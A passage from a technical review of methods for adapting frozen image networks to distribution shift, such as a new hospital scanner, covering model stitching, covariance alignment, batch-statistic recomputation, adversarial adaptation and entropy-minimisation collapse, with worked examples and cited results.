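When the stitching layers were trained with the task loss, a layer often scored better joined to another layer than to itself. The difference can be tiny, so the second part of the study is stronger evidence. For each layer, Balogh and Jelasity trained a detector to distinguish the layer's ordinary features from unfamiliar ones, which came from images unrelated to the task. They then ran the detector on the stitching layers' outputs.

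In most cases the detector could completely separate the task-trained features from ordinary ones, so the stitched networks were highly accurate even though their receiving layers were getting features unlike any they had received in training. The main exceptions were early layers stitched to themselves or to their counterparts. In the transformers, and near the top of the convolutional networks, even stitching a layer to itself could produce unfamiliar features, although the stitching layer had started as the identity.

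Direct matching gave high accuracy only when the features looked ordinary to the detector. A failure of direct matching therefore shows up as low accuracy, whereas task-loss training can fail while accuracy stays high. Balogh and Jelasity tested only image classifiers and say they do not know how general the problem is. Many of their pairings were harder than a change of scanner, because one linear layer had to make up for several missing layers of processing.

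### A stricter test

Two network halves can be stitched together accurately even if they use different information. In *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025) stitched networks trained on different tasks and types of data into image classifiers. This worked even when they replaced the features with clustered random noise. Clusters are enough when each one belongs to a single class, because a map can send each cluster to a point that the frozen layers assign to that class.

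*Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg, 2026; first posted in 2025) proposes a test that such a stitch should fail. Every network ignores some differences between inputs. The test requires that when the lower half represents two inputs identically, the upper half must treat them alike, both in its own complete network and in the stitched one.

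To apply the test, they start from random noise and adjust it until the lower half gives it nearly the same features as a real training image. They repeat this for every image, train the stitching layer on these artificial inputs to reproduce the receiving network's responses to them, and then test on ordinary images. If the receiving network depends on the same cues as the lower half, it responds to each artificial input much as it does to the real image, and the layer learns a useful map. If it depends on other cues, its responses are unrelated to the image, and the stitched network fails. Training on labels would not work here because labels contain no information about how the receiving network responds.

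In one experiment, they trained the lower network on CIFAR-10 images with coloured pixels that indicated the class, and the receiving network on ordinary CIFAR-10 images. Under standard stitching, the joined network agreed closely with the receiving network in the deep layers, whichever objective they used. Under the stricter test, agreement soon fell to chance.

Another experiment added class-revealing pixels to the images used to fit the stitching layer, though neither frozen half had been trained on such pixels. Under standard stitching, the layer learned to use them whether it was fitted by direct matching or with the task loss. This happens even with direct matching because the receiving network's features vary with the class, so anything that predicts the class helps to predict them. An adapter can therefore learn a shortcut from the adaptation data, such as a hospital's mark that appears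 mostly on slides with tumours, even though every original weight stays fixed. Fitting the layer on the artificial inputs removed most of the effect.

The requirement closely resembles the condition for a correcting map to exist, which is that contents sharing a target feature must also share a source feature. The test is not fully reliable, because with a large vision transformer and one of the objectives, it indicated poor agreement between a network and itself. Athanasiadis and colleagues also point out that nobody has an independent measure of how similar two networks are, and they tested only image classifiers.

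### Training through many frozen layers

Training an adapter on the task loss can also give poor accuracy, because the gradient has to pass back through every frozen layer above the adapter. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2018) described this problem in *Network Transplanting*, where they tried to build one large network from parts of others. For example, they wanted to connect the lower layers of a network that recognises cats to the upper layers of one that recognises dogs, with a small adapter between the two frozen parts. They argue that the upper layers specialise during training in a small region of the possible features. A new adapter mostly produces features outside that region, where the upper layers block much of the signal, so the gradients that reach the adapter carry little information about how to improve it. The adapter may also map many different inputs to the same point, and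 later training has trouble separating them.

Their remedy, back-distillation, uses a second network, the teacher, that already performs the task on the features in question. It trains the adapter so that the output's sensitivity to each feature matches the teacher's. In a first test, they cut five trained classifiers in two, shuffled the features at the cut, and inserted an adapter to reconnect the halves. Each classifier recognised one kind of animal, and the intact classifiers misclassified about 1.8% of images on average. An adapter of one convolutional layer trained with the task loss averaged 9.8% error with 100 labelled images and 38.8% with ten. Back-distillation averaged 1.7% with 100 images and 1.8% with none.

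The harder test connected the lower layers for four other animals to the upper layers of the dog classifier. With 100 labelled images, back-distillation cut the error from 15.7% to 7.1%, but with ten it made almost no difference (38.7% against 39.3%). Back-distillation is of limited use for domain adaptation because an engineer with a new scanner rarely has a teacher that works on that scanner's features.

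The same difficulty appears in much larger networks. Mai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Model Stitching In the Foundation Model Era*, stitched together vision models that different groups had trained on different data. In one pairing, they joined the lower layers of DINOv2, trained on images alone, to the upper layers of SigLIP2, trained on images with text, and trained a new output layer on top to classify satellite images. When they joined the models after layer 2 of 24, training the map on the task loss from a random start reached only 25.1% accuracy, compared with 49.4% for direct matching. The task loss did well at deep layers, where few frozen layers remained above the joint.

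Direct matching had a weakness of its own in these models. The error at the joint was very small, but the frozen layers above amplified it, and the final features ended up much further from the correct ones. Mai and colleagues therefore matched the output of the frozen layers instead, and minimised

E‖h(A(g₁(x))) − h(g₂(x))‖²,

where g₁ and g₂ are the lower layers of the two networks. This needs pairs but no labels, and it penalises an error at the joint according to its effect further up. At layer 2 it reached 51.4%. Task-loss training from that solution left accuracy about the same, at 51.7%, but from the direct-matching solution it gave only 33.1%. At layer 22, layers fitted this way on 1.1 million general images did nearly as well on satellite photographs as layers fitted on satellite photographs (53.8% against 54.7%), so the map did not depend much on the particular images used to fit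 it.

Computing the direct-matching error is also a quick way to rule out bad places for an adapter. *Stitched Value Model for Diffusion Alignment* (2026) compares pairs of layers to join by computing the least-squares error for each pair and then training the joined network in full. Where the error was about ten times higher, the score on an image-retrieval test fell from around 49 to below 5, and further training did not repair it. Among the pairs with low error, the error did little to predict which would do best.

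### How much freedom to give the adapter

A larger adapter can correct more complicated shifts, but it can also satisfy the training signal with more kinds of wrong map. When Zhang and colleagues reconnected their cut classifiers without labelled images, an adapter with one convolutional layer had an error of 1.8%. An adapter with three layers had an error of 49.9%, no better than guessing, because it had learned a shortcut that satisfied the sensitivity signal. With 100 labelled images, the three-layer adapter's error fell to 2.4%.

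A map with too little capacity also loses accuracy, and how much it loses depends on the training signal. Csiszárik and colleagues limited their stitching layer to combining 4, 8 or 16 directions in feature space. Training the layer on the task loss gave higher accuracy than fitting it by least squares, which uses the few available directions to match the features that vary most, whether or not the layers above need them. In experiments by Mai and colleagues, mapping from DINOv2 to SigLIP2 at layer 2 gave 26.1% with a linear layer and 51.7% with a two-layer network. In the opposite direction, the linear layer was almost as good, at 50.3% against 53.8%.

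When the adapter is flexible enough to learn the task itself, accuracy is weaker evidence that it has corrected anything. *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (2025) suggests measuring how much of the task the adapter learns by stitching from a network with random weights, whose features reflect no training. Mai and colleagues instead inserted the same trainable layer into a single network. SigLIP2 alone, with a new output layer, was 53.5% accurate on satellite images. Adding the trainable layer after layer 22 raised this to 68.9%, and the stitched network reached 71.8%, so most of the gain came from the extra layer learning the task. The equivalent control for a feature adapter is to train it on source data, where there is no shift to correct, so any improvement must come from learning the task.

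## Matching means and covariances without labels

A hospital that installs a new scanner may have thousands of new slides but no diagnoses for them and no scans of the same slides from the old machine. It can still compare the network's features for the new slides, as a group, with those for the old ones. The simplest methods compute the mean and spread of each set of features and choose a map that makes them match. During adaptation, these methods need only the mean and spread of the old features, not the old data.

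### One feature at a time

Suppose a feature has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1 on source data, and a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 3 on target data. The map that makes them agree is

A(v) = 2 + 1 × (v − 5)/3.

A target value of 8 lies one standard deviation above the target mean, so the map sends it to 3, which is one standard deviation above the source mean.

If the new scanner turns a source value s into 3s − 1, this correction is exactly right to map 8 back to 3, because 3 × 3 − 1 = 8. But a scanner that turns s into 11 − 3s would produce the same mean and standard deviation, and the 8 would then have come from 1, not 3. Matching the statistics works when the new scanner shifts and scales the feature without reversing it, and when the two sets of slides have the same mix of content.

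### Whitening and colouring

A shift can also change how features vary together. The covariance matrix C holds the variance of each feature on its diagonal and the covariance of each pair of features elsewhere. If μ_s and C_s are the source mean and covariance, and μ_t and C_t are the target's, the map

A(v) = μ_s + C_s^(1/2) C_t^(−1/2) (v − μ_t)

gives the target features the source's mean and covariance. Here C^(1/2) is the symmetric matrix that gives C when multiplied by itself. Multiplying by C_t^(−1/2), called whitening, makes the features uncorrelated, each with a variance of 1. Multiplying by C_s^(1/2), called colouring, then gives them the variances and correlations of the source.

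Suppose two features have mean 0 and variance 1 in both domains, but are uncorrelated in the source and have a correlation of 0.8 in the target. Correcting each feature separately would change nothing. Target points spread widely along the diagonal where the two features are equal (variance 1.8) and little across it (variance 0.2), so whitening shrinks the common point (1, 1) to (0.75, 0.75) and stretches the rare point (1, −1) to (2.24, −2.24). Colouring then changes nothing, because the source features are uncorrelated and have variance 1.

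Other maps match the statistics equally well, because the matrix C_s^(1/2) R C_t^(−1/2) gives the target features the source covariance for any rotation R. The formula above sets R to the identity, so it makes no correction for a shift that leaves every mean and covariance unchanged.

A full covariance also takes many examples to estimate. With 300 features, there are 300 means and 300 variances to estimate, but the covariance matrix has 45,150 distinct entries. A covariance estimated from n examples has non-zero variance in at most n − 1 directions, and whitening would divide by zero in the rest. The usual remedy, described in *Correlation Alignment for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2016), is to add a small constant to the diagonal of each covariance matrix.

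### Batch statistics

The means and variances that Eastwood and colleagues recomputed for each hospital are stored in batch-normalisation layers. Such a layer subtracts the mean from each feature, divides by the standard deviation, and then applies a learned scale and offset. In *Revisiting Batch Normalization For Practical Domain Adaptation*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2016) replaced the stored values in every such layer with those of the target data. This gives the same output as keeping the stored values and feeding A(v) to the layer, so the method amounts to one feature adapter per normalisation layer, with nothing to train. Li and colleagues avoided full covariances because a batch usually has fewer images than the layer has features.

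They reasoned that the weights hold what a network knows about the labels, while the stored statistics reflect the domain. In support, they found that a linear classifier given the means and variances of one batch could tell almost perfectly which of two image collections the batch came from. Average accuracy rose only modestly, however, from 75.5% to 76.7% on a benchmark of office objects photographed in three ways.

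Recomputing the statistics helped much more on corrupted images. *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation* (Schneider, Rusak and colleagues, 2020) tested 25 networks on ImageNet-C, which applies 15 kinds of corruption, such as noise, blur and fog, to ImageNet photographs. The accuracy of ResNet-50, a standard network, rose from 39.2% to 50.7%. Most of the 25 networks improved by a similar amount.

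With few target images, they blended the old and new statistics:

μ = (N μ_s + n μ_t) / (N + n),

where n is the number of target images and N sets how much the source counts. In the one-feature example, a batch of 8 images with a mean of 5 and N = 16 gives a blended mean of 3. With this setting, even one image improved on the unadapted network. Without the source's contribution, the method needed about 8 images to break even and 16 to 32 to get nearly the full gain.

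Schneider and colleagues also found cases where the method helps little or not at all. It did not reduce the error on ImageNet-A, a set of unmodified photographs that such networks almost always misclassify. On ObjectNet, which shows everyday objects in unusual settings, the error fell only from 78.2% to 76.0%. They conclude that corrupted images still contain the features the network relies on, whereas on these two datasets the main problem is the features it learned. Networks pretrained on 3.5 billion images did not improve either, and one got slightly worse.

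*Evaluating Prediction-Time Batch Normalization for Robustness under Covariate Shift* (Nado, Padhy and colleagues, 2020) found the same pattern, with large gains on corrupted images and mixed results on natural shifts and pretrained networks. It also measured calibration, the agreement between a network's confidence and how often it is right. Corruption pushes features outside the range the later layers were trained on, where a network can be confidently wrong. The new statistics moved the features back into that range, to regions where the network was less certain, and calibration improved.

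### CORAL and the cost of a full covariance

*Return of Frustratingly Easy Domain Adaptation* (Sun, Feng and Saenko, 2015) introduced correlation alignment, or CORAL, which matches full covariances. It whitens the source features, colours them with the target's covariance, and trains a new classifier on the result, using the source labels. A feature adapter works in the opposite direction, moving target features to match the source. Sun and colleagues also tried that direction and found that it did worse, perhaps because a classifier trained on the moved source features can use both the source labels and the structure of the target data. Training a new classifier isn't an option when the network's upper layers are frozen.

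In *Input- and Feature-Space Correction for Cross-Hospital IHC Grading*, Lee, Gallardo and Kanan (2026) compared these corrections on grading how strongly tissue stains for a protein. They took features from two frozen networks trained on pathology images, transformed one hospital's labelled features to match the other hospital's statistics, and trained a linear classifier on the transformed features. The table gives the average F1 score over the three grades (1 is perfect) for six transfers between hospitals.

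| Statistics matched | UNI network (1,024 features) | Virchow2 network (2,560 features) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.566 | 0.530 |
| Mean | 0.677 | 0.665 |
| Mean and variance of each feature | 0.686 | 0.677 |
| Full covariance (CORAL) | 0.605 | 0.637 |

Matching the mean gave most of the benefit, and matching the full covariance gave less than matching the mean alone. The suggested explanation is that there were too few target data to estimate a covariance well, since each transfer had at most about 750 unlabelled tiles, fewer than the number of features. A more careful estimator of the covariance helped only slightly, at 0.617 and 0.641.

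These methods all need the source statistics. If these weren't saved, *Test-time Correlation Alignment* instead uses the correlations of the target inputs on which the network is most certain. A weakness is that any change common to all the target inputs is also present in the most certain ones.

### Aligning every block of a transformer

Vision transformers normally have no batch-normalisation layers, so an engineer has to insert the map. FOA, the method Niu, Miao and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Test-Time Model Adaptation with Only Forward Passes*, includes a very simple one, which adds the difference between the source mean and a running average of the target mean to the feature that enters the classifier. On ImageNet-C, this shift alone raised the accuracy of ViT-Base, a standard vision transformer, from 55.5% to 59.1% and added almost no running time. However, it worsened calibration,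 increasing the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 10.5 to 12.7 points.

The full method also searches for extra input vectors that make the predictions more confident and bring each layer's statistics closer to those of the source data. It reached 66.3%, with a calibration gap of 3.2 points, but ran each batch through the network 28 times. Statistics from 32 unlabelled source images were enough.

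*Architecture-Agnostic Test-Time Adaptation via Backprop-Free Embedding Alignment* (Ma, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) extended the idea to full covariances and to every block, or repeated group of layers, in the network. The method, called PEA, was motivated by plots in which corruptions shift, stretch and rotate the clusters of features. These plots are weak evidence that the features really rotate, because they use t-SNE, which draws high-dimensional data in two dimensions without preserving distances or directions.

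Before deployment, PEA computes the mean and covariance of the source features at each block. For ViT-Base, these take about 30 megabytes. In use, each batch goes through the network twice. The first pass measures how far the features at each block l have moved:

d_l = ‖μ_s,l − μ_b,l‖ + ‖σ²_s,l − σ²_b,l‖,

where μ_b,l and σ²_b,l are the means and variances of the current batch. PEA rescales these distances so that the smallest becomes a weight of 0 and the largest a weight of 1:

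w_l = (d_l − min d) / (max d − min d).

On the second pass, it applies whitening and colouring at each block and blends the result Y_l with the original features F_l:

F′_l = (1 − w_l) F_l + w_l Y_l.

If three blocks have distances of 2, 5 and 8, their weights are 0, 0.5 and 1. At the middle block, a feature of 8 that the full correction would change to 3 becomes 5.5. Because the weights depend only on how the blocks' distances compare with one another, the block with the largest distance always gets the full correction, even on source data, where the distances come only from sampling error.

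The covariance of a single batch is noisy, so PEA keeps a running average of the target mean and covariance. Each new batch contributes 2%, and its influence halves after about 34 more batches. This average lags when the corruption changes, so PEA discards it and starts again from the current batch if the network's predictions suddenly become much less certain. The restarts mattered little on CIFAR100-C, a corrupted set of small photographs in 100 classes. Changing the threshold so that PEA restarted only once or twice instead of about 17 times changed accuracy by less than a point.

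PEA can also run flipped and cropped copies of each image through the network and average the predictions. Ma and colleagues added the components one at a time and measured the accuracy of ViT-Base.

| Version | CIFAR100-C | ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 61.6 | 55.5 |
| Covariance alignment at every block, unweighted | 67.0 | 25.2 |
| With weights for each block | 68.3 | 52.9 |
| With weights and running averages | 75.7 | 64.5 |
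| With weights, running averages and image copies | 77.0 | 66.5 |

(The paper's summary of its CIFAR results gives the figures in the CIFAR100-C column under CIFAR10-C. The ablation and the results for individual corruptions agree on CIFAR100-C.)

On ImageNet-C, unweighted alignment cut the network's accuracy by more than half. Ma and colleagues attribute this to unreliable estimates from single batches. A batch of 64 images can contain at most 64 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, so its covariance depends heavily on which classes it contains. Alignment tries to remove the effect of this class mix along with the shift, at each block in turn. Even with weights, the adapted network was less accurate than the unadapted one until they added running averages.

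The ablation doesn't include running averages without the weights, so the separate effect of each is unclear. It also has no version that matches only means and variances, so the added benefit of matching covariances is unknown. Part of the last gain may come from averaging several predictions rather than from better alignment.

The benefit varied with the type of corruption. Without the image copies, accuracy rose from 32.6% to 63.5% under reduced contrast and from 46.0% to 69.9% under elastic distortion, but only from 56.7% to 57.7% under Gaussian noise. Reduced contrast changes every image in much the same way, so a single map can undo much of it. Noise differs from image to image, and Ma and colleagues observed that it scatters features irregularly. PEA took 0.31 seconds per batch, compared with 0.18 for the unadapted network and 3.33 for FOA with 27 passes.

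### Shifts that bend a feature

An affine map can't undo a nonlinear change in a feature. Suppose a feature takes the values 1, 2 and 3 equally often in the source, and the new scanner squares them to give 1, 4 and 9. Matching the source mean and standard deviation maps these to about 1.09, 1.84 and 3.07, rather than back to 1, 2 and 3.

Mehrbod, Vianna and colleagues, in *Test Time Adaptation Using Adaptive Quantile Recalibration*, match percentiles instead. They store 101 percentiles of each feature on source data, from the minimum to the maximum, and map each percentile of the target batch to the corresponding source percentile, interpolating linearly in between. In the example, this recovers 1, 2 and 3. They prove that for a network with one hidden layer, the method recovers the source features exactly if the shift applies an increasing function to each feature. Matching the mean and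 variance leaves an error unless that function is a straight line. The proof assumes that both distributions are known exactly and have the same mix of content.

The bending seems to account for a small part of the lost accuracy. On moderately corrupted ImageNet images, ResNet-50 was 41.6% accurate without adaptation, 53.1% with recomputed means and variances, and 54.4% with percentile matching. Percentile matching also works in networks without batch normalisation, and it raised the accuracy of a fine-tuned ViT-Base from 60.0% to 63.8%. But it treats each feature separately, so it can't correct changes in the correlations between features.

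It is also sensitive to the extremes, and the range of values in a small batch is usually narrower than the true range. Mehrbod and colleagues therefore averaged the extremes of 1,000 small samples of source data, which raised accuracy from 30.8% to 33.7% with batches of 128. Clipping the extreme 1% at each end instead reduced accuracy to 3.4%.

### Moving the classes to the data

Khazem and Mohamed Serouis (2026), in *Adapting Without Gradients*, leave the target features where they are and move a description of the source classes instead. Their method, CASTER, stores the mean, covariance and frequency of each class in the source features, using only the directions that best separate the classes. For each target batch it computes the map

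T(u) = μ_t + C_t^(1/2) C_s^(−1/2) (u − μ_s),

with a small constant added to each covariance. It uses T to move each class's mean and reshape its covariance, then treats the classes as Gaussian (bell-shaped) clouds and assigns each target feature to the class that fits it best. When a batch is small relative to the number of directions, it uses only the variances.

Suppose the source in the one-feature example has two classes, centred on 1 and 3. T moves the centres to 2 and 8, so a target value of 8 belongs to the second class. A feature adapter would send 8 to 3 and choose the same class. T is the exact inverse of the whitening and colouring map, so moving the classes with T is equivalent to adapting the features, apart from a small constant that CASTER adds to the class covariances.

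Unlike a feature adapter, CASTER replaces the frozen classifier with the Gaussian one, so its results show how well the frozen features still separate the classes, but they don't show whether the original upper layers would behave as before. On CIFAR-10-C, the corrupted version of CIFAR-10, it raised the average accuracy of two networks with batch normalisation from 72.0% to 85.7%, the same as methods that update weights during use. For four networks with layer normalisation, which does not use batch statistics, the gain was much smaller, from 86.7% to 87.4%.

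On ImageNet-C, with 64 images per batch, CASTER's map and Gaussian classifier together lost 21.2 points compared with the frozen classifier. Khazem and Mohamed Serouis attribute this to the batch size, since 64 images are too few to show how 1,000 classes are arranged. However, the Gaussian classifier alone lost 19.0 points, so replacing the classifier caused most of the loss, and moving the classes with the map added only 2.2 points.

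### Deciding when to fall back

CASTER therefore tests each batch before using its new classifier. It takes the target features that the new classifier labels with high confidence, maps them back to the source, and averages them by predicted class. If the map is right, each average should lie near the source mean of its class. The test statistic is

r = (largest distance between such an average and its class mean) / (smallest distance between two source class means).

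Both distances are measured relative to the spread within classes, so rescaling a feature does not change r. If the two closest source classes are 4 units apart and the worst average is off by 3, r is 0.75. If it is off by 6, r is 1.5, and the features could easily belong to another class. CASTER uses the new classifier if r is at most 0.8 and there are enough confidently classified images from enough classes. Otherwise it returns the frozen network's prediction.

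On ImageNet-C the test rejected every batch, so CASTER had no effect on the results. Across 307 combinations of network, dataset and corruption, always using the new classifier lost 3.35 points on average, while using it only when the test allowed it gained 1.69. Any threshold between 1.0 and 3.9 gave a slightly larger gain. For ResNet-50 alone, the paper reports the same average loss of 3.35 points but a gain of only 1.00 with the test, and it doesn't explain the difference.

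The test is good at catching large accuracy losses. In every combination that lost more than 10 points, r was above 3.9, although it was 8.9 in at least one harmless case. The test can't predict how much adaptation will help, although among the other combinations a higher r went with a larger gain, probably because a bigger shift both raises r and leaves more lost accuracy to recover.

Khazem and Mohamed Serouis then applied the same test to Tent, a method that adjusts a network's normalisation layers to make its predictions more confident. On CIFAR-10-C, Tent improved ResNet-50 by about 15 points, but the test accepted only 4.3% of its updates and kept 0.6% of the gain. It rejected Tent's updates most often where they helped most. They explain that the test examines the features before Tent changes them, so it has no information about the features Tent will produce. This explains why the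 test can't evaluate Tent's updates, but not why it accepted so few of them when it accepted 91.0% of CASTER's own on the same benchmark. Such a test should be checked separately with each method it is meant to protect.

### What a batch contains

Label shift misleads all of these methods, and a single batch can have an extreme form of it.

Suppose a source feature comes from two equally common classes, centred on 1 and 3, each with a standard deviation of 0.2, so that overall it has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of about 1. A new batch comes from the same scanner, with no shift, but every image in it belongs to the second class, so its mean is 3 and its standard deviation is 0.2. Matching the batch's mean and standard deviation to the source's moves its centre to 2, on the boundary between the classes, and stretches its spread fivefold. The classifier then mislabels about half the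 batch, including an image with a value of 2.9, which becomes about 1.5. Matching only the mean would also put the centre on the boundary, and matching percentiles would spread the batch over both classes.

This can happen by accident, because many datasets store their images in order of class. Khazem and Mohamed Serouis found that some of their early tests had used ordered data, so many batches came almost entirely from one class. The apparent failures in those tests disappeared once they shuffled the images.

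Running averages help if the classes in the stream change quickly enough. With PEA's settings, most of the average comes from about the last 50 batches, or 3,200 images. These cover most of ImageNet's classes if the images arrive shuffled, but only about 64 classes if they arrive sorted by class, with 50 images per class as in ImageNet-C.

Larger batches give better estimates of the mean and covariance, but a user may have to wait for enough images to fill them. PEA, which uses running averages and image copies, reached 66.5% accuracy on ImageNet-C with batches of 64 and 63.3% with batches of 4. With one image at a time, Ma and colleagues report 61.6%, which is still above the 55.5% of the unadapted network.

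A batch can also mix several shifts, and no single affine map undoes fog in one image and noise in another. When Schneider and colleagues shuffled all the corruptions together, recomputing the statistics reduced the error only from 61.1% to 60.9%. PEA helped more in a similar test on CIFAR100-C, raising ViT-Base's accuracy from 61.6% to 72.0% on mixed corruptions, compared with 75.7% when the corruptions arrived one after another. One explanation is that the corruptions shared some effects on the features, which an average correction could remove.

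## Matching whole distributions, and why a perfect match can be wrong

Two sets of features can have the same mean and covariance but different shapes, for example when one forms two tight clusters and the other a single cloud. Some methods therefore try to match the whole distribution, still without target labels. They use one of three training signals: a second network that learns to distinguish adapted target features from source features, stored histograms of the source features, or the confidence of the frozen classifier.

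Most of these methods retrain a copy of g below the frozen h instead of adding a map after g. The copy is a very flexible adapter, often with millions of weights. It can recover information that the old g discarded, but it also has many more ways than a map would to match the distribution while getting the content wrong.

### Training against a discriminator

Tzeng, Saenko and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Discriminative Domain Adaptation*, proposed a method called ADDA. It first trains an encoder g and a classifier h on labelled source data. It then freezes both and makes a copy of the encoder, g′, for the target data. A new network D, the discriminator, takes a feature vector and outputs the probability that it came from the source. Training alternates between D and g′. D minimises

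−E[log D(g(x_s))] − E[log(1 − D(g′(x_t)))],

so it learns to give source features a high probability and target features a low one. The target encoder minimises

−E[log D(g′(x_t))],

so it learns to produce features that D takes for source features. In use, target images pass through g′ and then the original h.

For a given encoder, the best possible discriminator D outputs p_s/(p_s + p_t) at each point, where p_s and p_t are the densities of source and target features there. For example, it outputs 0.25 where target features are three times as common as source features. The encoder's loss is lower where source features are relatively more common, so training moves target features towards those places. This stops only when the two distributions match and D outputs 0.5 everywhere.

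Earlier adversarial methods trained the encoder to maximise the discriminator's loss directly. Early in training, D can easily recognise target features, so the gradient nearly vanishes. If D outputs 0.01 for a target feature, the gradient with respect to D's score before the sigmoid has a size of 0.01 under the earlier objective and 0.99 under ADDA's.

ADDA worked well on digits, raising accuracy from 57.1% to 90.1% when the source was one collection of handwritten digits (USPS) and the target was another (MNIST), and from 60.1% to 76.0% when the source was photographed house numbers and the target was MNIST. In a harder test, the source was colour photographs of indoor objects in 19 classes and the target was depth images, which record distance instead of colour. Accuracy rose only from 13.9% to 21.1%, compared with 46.8% for a network trained on labelled depth images. The unadapted network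 had labelled most of the depth images as pillows. ADDA raised accuracy on counters from 2.9% to 44.7%, but it did not recover the three classes in which the unadapted network had got nothing right, and it lowered accuracy on pillows and nightstands.

### Stored histograms

ADDA needs the source data during adaptation because its discriminator compares source features with target features. Feature Restoration, which Eastwood and colleagues developed for measurement shift (a change in how data are recorded, not in their content), needs only a summary of the source data. Before deployment, it stores a histogram of each feature on the source data. At deployment, it retrains the encoder until the histograms of the target features match the stored ones, while the classifier stays frozen.

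An ordinary histogram gives no gradient, because a small change in a feature usually leaves it in the same bin. Feature Restoration therefore uses soft bins, which divide each value between neighbouring bins in proportions that change smoothly. If s_db is the share of source values of feature d that fall in bin b, and t_db is the target share, the loss is

Σ_d ½ Σ_b (s_db − t_db) log(s_db / t_db),

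plus the same sum over the classifier's raw class scores. With two bins, a source split of 50/50 and a target split of 90/10 give a loss of 0.44, and equal splits give zero.

With ten bins, separate histograms for 300 features need only 3,000 stored numbers, whereas a joint histogram would have 10³⁰⁰ cells. But separate histograms don't record how features vary together. Suppose two source features each take the values −1 and +1 equally often and independently of each other. If the two target features also take these values equally often but always have the same sign, their histograms still match the source's. A class score that adds the two features would differ, taking the values −2, 0 and 2 on the source but only −2 and 2 on the target. This is one reason to match the class scores as well. Leaving them out lowered accuracy on CIFAR-100-C from 65.5% to 62.3%. Eastwood and colleagues acknowledge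 that matching each feature separately guarantees a joint match only if the features are independent.

The bottom-up version retrains the first block of layers alone for several passes through the data, then the first two blocks together, and so on. This suits changes such as brightness or blur, which are best corrected in the early layers.

### Confidence under the frozen classifier

SHOT, from Liang, Hu and Feng (2020), in *Do We Really Need to Access the Source Data?*, stores nothing about the source features. It relies on the fact that a trained classifier usually gives confident predictions on source data and spreads them over many classes. If the target encoder produces source-like features, its predictions should look the same. SHOT therefore freezes h and retrains the encoder to minimise

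−E[Σ_k p_k log p_k] + Σ_k p̂_k log p̂_k,

where p_k is the predicted probability of class k for one image and p̂_k is its average over all target images. The first term is the entropy of the predictions, which is zero when every prediction is certain. The second, the diversity term, is lowest when the average prediction gives every class the same share.

SHOT's third loss term corrects some early mistakes. Suppose an image of the second class gets the probabilities 0.4, 0.3, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1. Minimising entropy alone would push the first probability towards 1. For the third term, SHOT computes an average feature vector for each class, weighting the target images by their predicted probabilities, and provisionally labels each image with the class whose average is nearest. If the image lies among others of the second class, it gets that class's label, and training moves it towards that class.

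The diversity term is essential. On Office-Home, a benchmark of everyday objects in four visual styles, the unadapted network was 60.2% accurate. Minimising entropy alone lowered accuracy to 55.5%, and adding the diversity term raised it to 70.5%. The full method reached 71.8%.

The diversity term also assumes that the classes are about equally common. On VisDA-C, a benchmark where the source images are rendered and the target images are photographs, the entropy and diversity terms raised average accuracy per class from 46.6% to 80.4%, but lowered accuracy on cars from 67.6% to 50.7%. Cars make up 19% of the photographs, more than twice an equal share. The diversity term may have moved some cars into rarer classes, though Liang and colleagues did not test this.

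### How confidence training collapses

Suppose the classifier takes a single feature v and predicts class A with probability 1/(1 + e^(−v)). In the source data, class A lies at +1 and class B at −1. The new scanner adds 1.5, so class A lies at 2.5 and class B at 0.5. The adapter adds a constant c to the feature, and the correct value of c is −1.5.

Without adaptation the classifier labels every target image A, because both values are positive. Minimising entropy makes each prediction more certain, so it raises c, which moves class B further into the region labelled A. The entropy approaches zero as c grows but is 0.58 at the correct value of c, so the collapsed solution has the lower loss. Adding the diversity term reverses this, because it contributes −0.69 at the correct value, for a total of −0.11, while the collapsed solution scores 0.

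Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SaTeen*, describe the same process in large networks. Minimising entropy raises the score of whichever class is already most probable, so if a shift makes the network assign many different images to one class, the updates from those images add up. The paper proves, under certain assumptions, that when a large enough share of predictions goes to one class, the updates move the weights in a direction that raises that class's probability.

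They tested Tent, which updates only normalisation layers to make predictions more confident. On foggy ImageNet images, it lowered a ResNet-50's accuracy from 33.6% to 3.7%. On a vision transformer, it raised accuracy on foggy images from 47.4% to 66.4%, but lowered it from 6.7% to 1.7% under one type of noise. Tent also failed under less extreme shifts. With 15 medium-strength corruptions mixed together, it lowered the ResNet-50's accuracy from 54.0% to 33.1%. Normalisation layers hold only a tiny part of a network's weights, but training so few weights did not prevent collapse here.

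The usual remedy is to skip images whose predictions look unreliable. This helped in most of these tests, but not all. DeYO, which works this way, still fell to 3.5% on fog, and ReCAP reached 56.2% on fog but only 2.7% on images distorted as if through glass. According to *Entropy Minimization without Model Collapse* (2026), which studies medical images, such methods need settings chosen for each dataset and model. An engineer without target labels has no direct way to choose them.

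SaTeen adds a different safeguard. It cuts each image into patches, shuffles them to destroy the shapes, and trains the network to give the original and the shuffled version different predictions. A network that gives every image the same label cannot do this. SaTeen reached 60.3% on fog and did not collapse on any of the 15 corruptions with the ResNet-50.

### Accuracy against restored features

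In one experiment, Eastwood and colleagues directly checked whether each method had restored the source features. They made 13 altered versions of EMNIST, a set of handwritten characters in 47 classes, so each altered image had a clean original. After adaptation, they measured the distance between the features of each altered image and those the source network computed for its original. The table also gives the calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy. On the unaltered images, accuracy was 89.4% and calibration error was 2.3 points.

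| Method | Accuracy (%) | Calibration error | Distance from original features |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 29.5 | 30.8 | 3.2 |
| New batch statistics | 46.2 | 30.3 | 3.1 |
| Matching mean and full covariance | 67.9 | 17.4 | 2.0 |
| SHOT's entropy and diversity terms | 70.3 | 29.6 | 2.9 |
| Feature Restoration | 74.4 | 12.9 | 1.8 |
| Feature Restoration, bottom-up | 86.1 | 4.7 | 1.2 |

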